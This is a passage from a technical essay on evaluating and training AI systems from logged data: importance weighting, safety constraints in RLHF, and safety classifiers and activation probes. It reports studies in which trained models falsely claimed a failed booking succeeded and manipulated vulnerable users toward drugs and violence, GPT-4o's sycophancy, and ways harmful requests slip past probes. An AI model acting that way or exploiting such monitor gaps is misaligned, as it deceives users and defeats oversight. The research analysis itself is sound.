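Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, their ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about serious dangers. The judge might also favour models from its own company, OpenAI. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed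 the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

### What an auditor would need to repeat the work

| Requirement | Purpose | Nearest public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations chosen at random, with memories, settings and system prompts | Prefixes that match real use | WildChat or *SWE-chat* |
| The new model before release, with the product's filters and tools | A faithful environment | The model's public interface, after release |
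| The model's reasoning | Judging dishonesty | None for most leading models |
| Fixed grader instructions and human-labelled examples | Comparable rates with known grader error | The auditor's own grader |
| The same graders' results on real use after release | Checking the forecast | None |

The auditor should also publish a dated forecast before the release and keep any later revision separate. Public data can't replace results from real use. Sheahan and Carroll needed OpenAI's private rates to measure the errors in predictions made from WildChat, and no outsider can do the same for another company's models.

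On-site access could solve this without any conversation leaving the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms for this and three similar arrangements, including a secure workplace and rules for publication. An assessor with little time could first ask for a same-model replay, which needs no unreleased model. If the rates in the replay differed greatly from those in real use, the simulation would not yet be good enough for forecasting.

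## Training a new policy from logs

Training searches through many policies for the one with the best estimate, so it tends to find policies for which the estimate is badly wrong.

### How a policy can score well by avoiding the log

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to minimise the IPS estimate of harm in the running example. The assistant sees the full text of each request, so it can learn to treat every request differently. It could learn to reverse every logged decision, declining the 80,000 requests that the old assistant answered and answering the 20,000 that the old assistant declined. This policy never takes a logged action, so every record has a weight of zero and the estimated harm is zero. But it would answer 4,000 ordinary requests and 16,000 risky ones and cause 804 harms, almost three times as many as the old assistant.

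Avoidance is even easier when the actions are text. A language model can get an estimate near zero by making every logged answer improbable, no matter what it writes instead.

Penalizing refusals doesn't remove the problem. In this example, each harm adds a loss of 50, each refusal 1 and each harmless answer 0. The best simple policy is to answer ordinary requests and decline risky ones. The table compares it with three policies that exploit the log. A policy's true loss is its average loss per request if the same requests arrived again.

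| Policy | True cost | Mean weight | IPS | IPS with shifted costs | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer ordinary requests, decline risky ones | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Reverse every logged decision | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Undefined |
| Repeat every logged decision | 0.34 | 2.00 | 1.54 | −48.46 | 0.77 |
| Answer everything except the 276 requests that led to harm | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

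The shifted column subtracts 50 from every cost before weighting and adds it back afterwards. A policy that avoids a record then gets the worst possible cost for it instead of the best. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) recommends this shift because it makes the training objective an upper bound on the true cost. But the shift also lets a policy lower its estimate by increasing its total weight. The policy that repeats every logged decision has a mean weight of 2 and an estimated cost of −48.46, which is impossible.

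### Self-normalisation and a variance penalty

Counterfactual risk minimisation, the method in that 2015 paper, adds a penalty for uncertain estimates. It chooses the policy that minimises

V̂_M(π) + λ √(Var(π) / n)

where V̂_M is the clipped IPS estimate with shifted costs, Var(π) is the variance of the weighted costs, and the developer chooses λ. The penalty comes from an empirical Bernstein bound that holds for all policies in the family at once, so a larger family needs a larger λ.

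The variance penalty works only if the costs are shifted. With the original costs, the policy that reverses every decision has zero estimated cost and zero variance, so no penalty can rule it out. A very large λ brings the problem back even after the shift, because a policy that never makes the logged decisions still has zero variance.

In the running example, no value of λ makes this objective select the best policy. The best policy ranks ahead of the one that repeats every decision only if λ is at least about 90. But any λ above about 2.5 ranks the old policy ahead of the best one, because the old policy's estimate has less variance.

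Self-normalisation resolves this conflict by dividing by the sum of the weights:

V̂_SN(π) + λ √(Var_SN(π) / n)

The best policy then has a lower estimated loss than the old one (0.24 against 0.34) and a lower standard error (0.005 against 0.008).

Swaminathan and Joachims call this exploitation of the weights propensity overfitting. They tested both objectives on classification data. On one dataset with 22 labels, the logging policy averaged 3.4 wrong labels per document. Training with the variance penalty and positive costs drove the mean weight to 0.000, and the learned policy averaged 17.3 errors, worse than random guessing. Shifting the costs reduced this to 2.2, although the mean weight was 2.8. With self-normalisation, the mean weight was 0.94 and the policy averaged 2.1 errors, whether or not the costs were shifted. Self-normalisation without the variance penalty gave 3.6 errors,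 so the penalty still helped.

The last policy in the table has memorised which answers happened to cause harm, and neither correction detects this. Its self-normalised cost estimate is zero, with zero variance, and its mean weight of 0.99 gives little warning. This is ordinary overfitting, which a developer can detect by estimating the cost on records not used in training.

### Penalising actions with little evidence

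Another approach is to penalise individual actions that have few records. With r̂(x, a) for the estimated benefit of an action and b(x, a) for its margin of error, a pessimistic learner maximises

Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) [r̂(x, a) − b(x, a)]

Suppose the log contains 20 answers on an unusual topic, none of which led to harm. The estimated harm rate is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 14%. If one harm offsets the benefit of 50 answers, answering is worthwhile only when the harm rate is below 2%, so a pessimistic learner would decline to answer. It would start answering once the log contained about 150 answers without harm.

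When the analyst has estimated the propensities, small estimates are often unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) multiplies each weight by a further factor, chosen to limit the error under the least favourable plausible propensity. For records with large weights, the factor falls as the propensity becomes more uncertain. If the outcome were harm coded as 1, this would hide harm, as a cap on the weights would.

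In one of their simulations, 56.1% of the top five recommendations were relevant, compared with 55.2% for capped weights and 55.5% for ordinary supervised learning without weights. Self-normalising within each small training batch gave 26.2%. Weighting added little in this test, and self-normalisation isn't a safe default for every training procedure.

### Changing the policy only where the evidence supports it

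In safe policy improvement, the developer keeps the old policy unless the lower confidence bound on a change's estimated improvement is above zero. In the running example, declining all risky requests would reduce their average cost from 1.3 to 1.0, and the 95% lower bound on the reduction is 0.24, so the developer would make the change. On the topic with 20 harmless answers, the log doesn't contain enough evidence that answering more or answering less would be better. The assistant would therefore keep its old answer rate, whereas the pessimistic learner would stop answering.

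This method keeps the old policy's behavior, including its mistakes, where data are scarce. It therefore suits a system with a good safety record better than one that a developer is replacing because it was dangerous.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let a developer move only part of the way to a new policy. They cap the new policy's probabilities at a multiple β of the old ones and rescale them to add up to 1:

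π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x))

A very small β gives the old policy and a very large one gives the new policy. The method raises β from its lowest value while the weighted harm in the log, counting one extra record with the worst possible outcome, stays within a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 0.5%, and the new assistant would answer 90% of risky requests and handle ordinary ones as before. The method would choose a β of about 0.36, and the assistant would answer about 42% of risky requests.

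With exact weights, the average harm is guaranteed to be at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible outcome, and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. The second term can dominate when harm is rare. With a limit of 0.5% and an ε of 1%, the guarantee is only that harm stays below about 1.5%.

In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights. They tested the method on a small language model that proposed 32-token sequences, which were invalid if they broke a fixed rule. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The cap kept it near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% improved the best sequence found, probably because the model made fewer invalid attempts. These limits are far above any acceptable harm rate, and the weights for ordinary answers of several hundred tokens would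 be much more uneven.

### High-confidence safety constraints

The gate described earlier compares a new policy's reward with a limit. The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2019, extends this to any constraint a user can measure. If g is positive when a policy is unacceptable, the learning algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

An early version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), describes the team's previous work on policy improvement as a special case in which the only constraint is that average reward must increase.

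Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to score well on it. Here there are two such models, one for helpfulness and one, the cost model, for harmfulness. The developer splits the prompts into two sets. On the first set, the language model learns to be helpful subject to

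mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit and K is deliberately larger than a normal confidence bound would require. The trained model then writes responses to the second set. If the 95% upper bound on their mean cost, or a bound at another chosen level, is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test needs no importance weights because the new model writes the responses itself.

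In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. This result barely supports the guarantee, since a method that failed 9% of the time would have a 6% chance of passing all 30 trials. In a separate test, GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of responses from the new method and Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the guarantee. It judged the new method's response less harmful in 46 pairs and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 29.

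The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, which may not match real harm. The cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning unless the developer calibrates it. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to separate the scores of harmful responses from those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. A model can also have a low average score while giving some seriously harmful responses. If 95% of responses scored −2 and 5% scored 30, the mean would be −0.4 and the model could pass. The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts after release.

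### Reusing responses to train a language model

A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions that did well. With logged data and rewards rᵢ, it moves the model's parameters in the direction

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where ∇ log π points towards the parameter change that most increases the action's probability. For long texts, a few enormous weights would determine the result. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this by using only recent responses and limiting how far the model can move from the version that wrote them. The model writes a batch of responses, then goes through several updates on the same batch. For each token, PPO maximises

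min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and A measures how much better than expected the result was. With ε = 0.2, making a token with a good result more likely brings no further gain once ρ reaches 1.2, and making a token with a bad result less likely brings none once ρ falls to 0.8.

Using a separate ratio for each token avoids multiplying them across the whole text, but it leaves out how changes to earlier tokens affect which texts the model reaches. This bias is small when the model has barely changed since it generated the batch. PPO doesn't correct for the differences between the current model and a different model that produced a log months ago, and its clipping range isn't based on any limit on harm.

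Developers also train models on preferences between responses that another model wrote. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

where σ is the logistic function, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the strength of the comparison. Nothing in this objective corrects for which model wrote the responses. It also depends only on the gap between the two, so both can become less likely. If the preferred response falls from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.1%, the objective improves, but the freed 1.4% goes to responses that nobody has judged. A common safeguard is an extra term that rewards a high probability for the preferred response.

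One variant, weighted preference optimisation (WPO), gives more weight to pairs of responses that the current model is likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this is a correct importance weight only if the original model gave every response the same probability.

### When the reward model no longer fits the policy

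PPO has a related problem even though it generates new responses, because the reward model that scores them learned from old ones. As training continues, the language model's responses become less like those that people judged. Their reward scores keep rising while their quality stalls or falls.

In the earlier example of brief and detailed answers, a reward model too simple to distinguish the two kinds would learn the old assistant's overall rate of harmful answers, 5%. For the new assistant, which gives detailed answers more often, the best single rate would be 8.75%. Reweighting the old assistant's answers would correct this error, but labeling more of them would not.

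Ackermann and colleagues apply this idea to preference pairs. They retrain the reward model on the original labels and multiply each pair's loss by

w = [πᵢ(y⁺ | x) πᵢ(y⁻ | x)] / [π₁(y⁺ | x) π₁(y⁻ | x)]

where π₁ wrote the labelled responses and πᵢ is the current model. Ideally the reward model would be retrained after every update, but that would take too much computing, so they do it once or twice during training. They also change the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, so that it instead stays close to the version for which they last corrected the reward model.

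The tests used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often that model scored each method's responses above the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO or a similar method | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
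| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected method was best in every row, but the weights may not be the main reason. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 to control their variance, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. In a separate test on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model was enough to reach 67.5%. The full method with two stages instead of three reached 68.6%, only 1.1 points more. This test used a single random seed. The results support training in stages more strongly than they support reweighting.

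### Learning from users' reactions

Conversation logs contain thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, corrections and complaints, which cost much less than labels from paid reviewers. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) turns these reactions into training data without importance weights. A language model discards uninformative conversations, summarises each user's complaints as rules, and rewrites the response to follow them. The rewritten and original responses form a preference pair.

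The method then groups similar conversations and has the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the feedback. If the predictions are close to the real rules, the method trains a small add-on to the model using that group's pairs, and keeps it only if it passes a test. Otherwise, the method trains a critic that suggests revisions to the model's drafts. The reasoning is that feedback far from the model's predictions could be either valuable or noise, and the model can't distinguish the two.

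Microsoft's phi-4 scored 46.5 on long requests with short answers before training. DPO on all the pairs reduced this to 32.6, while the full method raised it to 52.6. The benchmark used simulated users and measured answer quality, so the results are only weak evidence about safety. A model that already predicts that users want agreement would probably predict a rule such as "be more supportive", and the method would then treat that feedback as low-risk.

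In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users reward harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. A booking assistant learned to say it had made a booking when its tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted support for them.

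The therapy chatbot did this even when only 2% of users gave such ratings. It identified them from hints in their background, such as being easily convinced, and behaved normally with everyone else. If manipulation raised approval among those 2% from 50% to 90%, average approval across all users would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

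Williams and colleagues used simulations and chose settings where they expected trouble. But each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the model, so importance weights would have had almost no mismatch to correct. The researchers attribute the manipulation to imperfect feedback, and they expect a stronger training method to make the manipulation more effective.

### Errors of weighting and errors of the reward

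Better weights can't help when the log records the wrong outcome, as the running example shows. Suppose the log records only thumbs-down ratings. Users give a thumbs-down to 30% of refusals but never to answers, because people who ask for dangerous instructions are pleased to get them. The old assistant has a thumbs-down rate of 6%, and a correct estimate of the rate for an assistant that answers everything is 0%. Training to minimize this rate would produce an assistant that answers everything, and harms would rise from 276 to 1,080.

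Adding a measure of harm helps only if it has enough weight. Suppose each thumbs-down carries a penalty of 1 and each harm a penalty of c, so that the average penalty is 0.3 for refusing a risky request and 0.05c for answering it. Training will then favour answering whenever c is below 6. A developer who adds other rewards for pleasing users could raise that threshold above c without changing the harm measure.

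OpenAI describes a similar shift in balance in a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

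The update had passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. A perfect off-policy estimate of user approval would have matched the live trial's result, so it would also have supported the release.

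A developer can distinguish the two kinds of error by running the new policy on a small scale, where that is safe, and having independent reviewers label a random sample of its responses. If the developer estimated a thumbs-down rate of 0% from the log but the rate in the trial is 4%, the weights or the outcome model are probably wrong. If the rate in the trial is also 0% but reviewers find harm in 1% of responses, the reward is wrong. The sample should include enough vulnerable users to examine separately, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 from a group that accounts for 2% of them.

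## Training safety classifiers on logs shaped by an earlier filter

Many AI products use a safety classifier to decide which requests to block. Developers usually train a new classifier on the product's log, but the old classifier determined what that log contains. If the old classifier blocked a request, the log doesn't show what would have followed. If it let a request through without flagging it, probably nobody reviewed that request.

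Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it for bail decisions, which Kleinberg et al. (2018) also studied. Court records show whether released defendants returned for their hearings, but not whether detained defendants would have, and the released defendants are not a random sample. Similarly, a lender must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the system that developers want to improve.

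Let g be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if not, and let z be 1 if someone observed g and 0 if not. The log contains only the product zg. A zero can mean that the request was harmless or that nobody observed g, and a classifier trained on the log will treat both cases as harmless.

Correcting for selective labels requires that every case had some chance of getting a label (overlap) and that there is no hidden confounder. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate when both conditions hold, but only a range when there is a hidden confounder. Overlap often fails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that cases people find easy to reject never enter the labelled data. A filter that blocks everything above a fixed score creates the same gap.

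### How blind spots survive retraining

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 5,000 are harmful. Its first filter is a list of keywords.

| Kind of request | Requests | Harmful | First filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for dangerous instructions | 4,000 | 2,400 (60%) | Blocks |
| Indirect request for them | 6,000 | 600 (10%) | Blocks |
| Role-play | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) | Allows |
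| Everything else | 970,000 | 0 | Allows |

The filter's recall, the share of harmful requests it blocks, is 3,000 / 5,000, or 60%. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is 30%.

After the first month, reviewers label all the blocked requests, and the developer counts everything else as harmless. The developer then trains a second filter to block any kind of request that is harmful at least 20% of the time. According to the labels, the harm rate is 60% for direct requests, 10% for indirect ones and zero for role-play, so the new filter blocks only direct requests. Precision doubles to 60%, but recall falls to 48%.

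In the second month, reviewers see only direct requests, so indirect ones now count as harmless too. Even if the developer lowers the threshold to 5% for the third filter, it will still block only direct requests. A 5% threshold at the start would have kept indirect requests blocked. The developer has lost the evidence that indirect requests can be harmful, unless the first month's labels are still in the training data. Measured recall has been 100% every month because reviewers only found harm in requests that the filter had blocked.

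Training on reported harms causes a different problem. Requests that the first filter blocked can't lead to reports, so the log would contain only harms from role-play. A second filter might learn to block role-play and allow direct and indirect requests, which would lower recall to 40%. The next month's reports would come only from direct and indirect requests, and the third filter might go back to blocking those and allowing role-play.

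In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat of the payment company Stripe describes this failure in fraud detection. A developer trains a fraud model, uses it to block suspicious payments, and trains a replacement a year later with the same method and amount of data. The replacement does much worse, both in validation and in use. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the old model rather than to fraudsters adapting, because the old model had blocked the payments that the new one needed for training.

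### Letting a few blocked cases through

Stripe solved this by letting through a random 5% of the payments its model would have blocked. Each of these payments represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so it gets a weight of 20 in training and evaluation, while payments the model would have allowed get a weight of 1.

Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Out of a million payments, the model allows 900,000, of which 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. It would block the other 100,000, but Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. The estimated number of fraudulent payments among the 100,000 is 4,000 × 20 = 80,000. Recall is therefore 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%, and precision is 80%. Stripe can use the same data to test any number of new models or blocking thresholds, whereas a live comparison tests only the versions that run in it.

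A fixed 5% release rate is wasteful, because the company pays for many obvious frauds and learns little from them. Manapat recommends a higher release probability for payments just above the blocking threshold and a very low one for the highest scores, perhaps one in 10,000. But a payment released with that probability has a weight of 10,000. When Stripe calculated recall over a moving 90-day window, the estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The random draw must also cover a customer's whole payment session, because someone whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row.

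When a developer can't release any blocked cases, differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing evidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which starts with the cases that the most lenient decision-maker allowed. Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to a lenient filter that blocks 500 of every 100,000 requests or a strict one that blocks 1,000. The new classifier can choose another 500 requests to block from the 99,500 that the lenient filter allowed, all of which have observed outcomes. Comparing the harm in the remaining 99,000 with the harm that the strict filter let through shows whether the classifier or the strict filter chose better. This provides no evidence about requests that the lenient filter blocked.

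### Grading a response that nobody receives

No one can observe fraud without first allowing it to happen. If the assistant's developer copied Stripe and let through 5% of the 10,000 requests that the first filter blocked, about 150 harmful requests would reach the model each month. With a language model, the developer can instead generate draft responses to all 10,000 blocked requests, or to a random sample, and send the drafts to a grader.

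Drafts also show how much the filter adds to the model's own refusals. Suppose the model would decline 2,000 of the 3,000 harmful requests that the filter blocks, but only 500 of the 2,000 harmful role-play requests that it allows. The filter would prevent 1,000 harmful responses and miss 1,500, so its recall would be 40% for harmful responses, compared with 60% for harmful requests. Its recall is lower for responses because it mostly blocks requests that the model would have declined anyway.

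A request and its response can also need different labels when the request has been rewritten, because rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google's classifiers on known cyberattack requests that a model had rewritten as stories. They used a grader to check that the response to each rewritten request was harmful.

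Developers still can't observe what users would have done with drafts that were never delivered. If the filter blocked an agent's command to delete files, the developer can run that command only in a sandbox.

### Measuring recall

Drafts of blocked requests say nothing about harmful requests that the filter allowed. Measuring recall therefore requires random reviews of both groups. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the first filter's 10,000 blocked requests and judge 60 harmful. They also read 990 of the other 990,000 and judge 2 harmful. The estimates are:

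- harmful requests blocked: 60/200 × 10,000 = 3,000
- harmful requests missed: 2/990 × 990,000 = 2,000
- recall: 3,000 / (3,000 + 2,000) = 60%

Without the second sample, the developer would have no evidence of any missed harm, and recall would look like 100%.

The 60% recall estimate is very imprecise because it depends on only two missed cases. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 240 to 7,200, so recall could be anywhere from 29% to 93%. Random error in the blocked sample alone would give a range of only 54% to 65%.

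Reviewing ten times as many allowed requests would narrow the range considerably. If 20 of 9,900 were harmful, recall would be between about 49% and 71%. The developer may be reluctant to pay for nearly 10,000 reviews of mostly harmless requests, but without them it can't tell a filter that catches 90% of the harm from one that catches a third.

### Training with weights

The same samples can train a new classifier. If ρᵢ is the probability that request i was chosen for labelling, and f(xᵢ) is the classifier's predicted probability that it is harmful, the weighted loss is

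L = Σᵢ (1/ρᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), gᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/ρᵢ)

where the sums cover the labelled requests and

ℓ(f, g) = −g ln f − (1 − g) ln(1 − f)

This loss is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the correct label. Weighting by 1/ρᵢ makes L an estimate of the average loss over all traffic. L is the self-normalised estimator with the decision to label in place of the logging policy's action.

In the example, ρ is 2% for blocked requests and 0.1% for the others, so their weights are 50 and 1,000. The two missed requests carry 40% of the total weight of harmful examples. A flexible classifier could memorise those two texts without learning to recognise similar ones. The 62 harmful examples have an effective sample size of only about 12.

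Capping the weights limits this problem. With a cap of 200, the two missed requests carry 12% of the harmful weight. However, harmful requests then make up 1.6% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% of real traffic, so the classifier's predicted probabilities will be too high. The developer should correct for this by choosing the blocking threshold on a random sample with uncapped weights.

A better way to reduce the weights is to label more informative requests. Uncertainty sampling selects the requests for which the current classifier's predictions are least certain. If the classifier gives intermediate scores to the 20,000 role-play requests and half of the 990 reviews go to them, reviewers will find about 50 harmful ones instead of 2, each with a weight of about 40 instead of 1,000.

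This produces a much better training set but doesn't raise the lower limit on recall. The other 970,000 requests now get only 495 reviews. Even if those reviews find nothing harmful, by the rule of three the group could still contain up to about 5,900 harmful requests, and recall could be as low as 28%. Uncertainty sampling also can't find harmful requests that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, so some requests must always be chosen for labelling at random.

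A complete procedure could work as follows:

1. Before the filter acts, draw a random sample of incoming requests for testing and another for setting the threshold. Keep both out of training.
2. From the remaining requests, choose some at random and some because the current classifier is uncertain about them. Record each request's overall chance of selection. For example, a request with a 0.1% chance of random selection and a separate 5% chance of selection for uncertainty has an overall chance of 1 − 0.999 × 0.95, or about 5.1%.
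3. Generate drafts for blocked requests, and have reviewers label the chosen requests without seeing the filter's decision.
4. Train the classifier with the weighted loss, capping the largest weights.
5. Set the threshold on the sample reserved for it, then measure recall and precision on the test sample without capping any weights.

Each user's requests should all go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a classifier could do well on the test by recognising a user's repeated attempts. The developer should also draw new samples regularly, because people will find ways around the new filter.

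### OpenAI's moderation system in 2022

An early system for moderating language models used several of these steps. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI sampled production traffic at random, removed personal information and scored the texts with the current classifier. It then labeled some texts chosen at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5.

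The test of this selection method started with 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds of labelling and retraining. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by the combined method contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen entirely at random. For threatening hate speech, the rarest category, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. The classifier's performance also improved more in every category than it did with random selection.

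Markov and colleagues also compared training data from different sources. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve on production traffic for three categories. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
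| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled production examples | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples improved the detection of hate, partly because the classifier learned from them not to rely on the mere mention of a group. They worsened the detection of graphic violence and hardly helped with self-harm. Labelled production examples made by far the biggest difference.

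Unlabelled production data helped most when production labels were unavailable. Markov and colleagues trained the classifier to avoid features that distinguish public texts from production ones. With only public labels, this training raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once they had production labels, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

For each category, auditors checked the labelling of ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier rated more likely undesired than not. This was much more informative than auditing random texts, nearly all of which were harmless, but it couldn't reveal undesired texts that both the annotators and the classifier had missed.

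### From synthetic data to real traffic

Developers often have to train on synthetic data because real examples are rare or private. Much recent work uses probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model already computes while processing a text, so probes need very little extra compute.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trains probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which an AI's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The paper tests the probes on six outside datasets, five of which contain natural text, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful responses.

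The average area under the ROC curve was above 0.91, so a random high-stakes conversation would score higher than a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. But at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. With similar error rates on the assistant's traffic, a probe would catch 2,150 of the 5,000 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 9,950 harmless ones, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first stage that passes uncertain cases to a classifier that uses more compute.

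The tests were also easier than real use. GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets as well as the training data, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases. In handwritten examples, the probe treated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding humour to a dangerous request could lower its score, as could placing it after a harmless request about a trip to Barcelona.

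Adding 32 real examples from the datasets used for testing improved the probes considerably, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

Kramár and colleagues faced a wider range of shifts when they built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, Google's language model. Their 3,175 training examples included 1,928 short attacks that security experts collected and labelled, and 1,206 harmless prompts, some from real traffic with personal information removed. The other 41 were synthetic attacks spread over several messages. They included no long prompts because training on them cost 22 times as much.

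The table compares three detectors: an ordinary attention probe, the probe the researchers selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to detect attacks. An attention probe gives each token a learned weight and averages over the whole text.

| Error | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
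| Missed attacks over several messages | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The attention probe missed most attacks in long prompts because a short harmful passage has little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower its score. But with this approach, longer text gives more chances for a false alarm. One probe that used the single highest-scoring token for each of its 20 components wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

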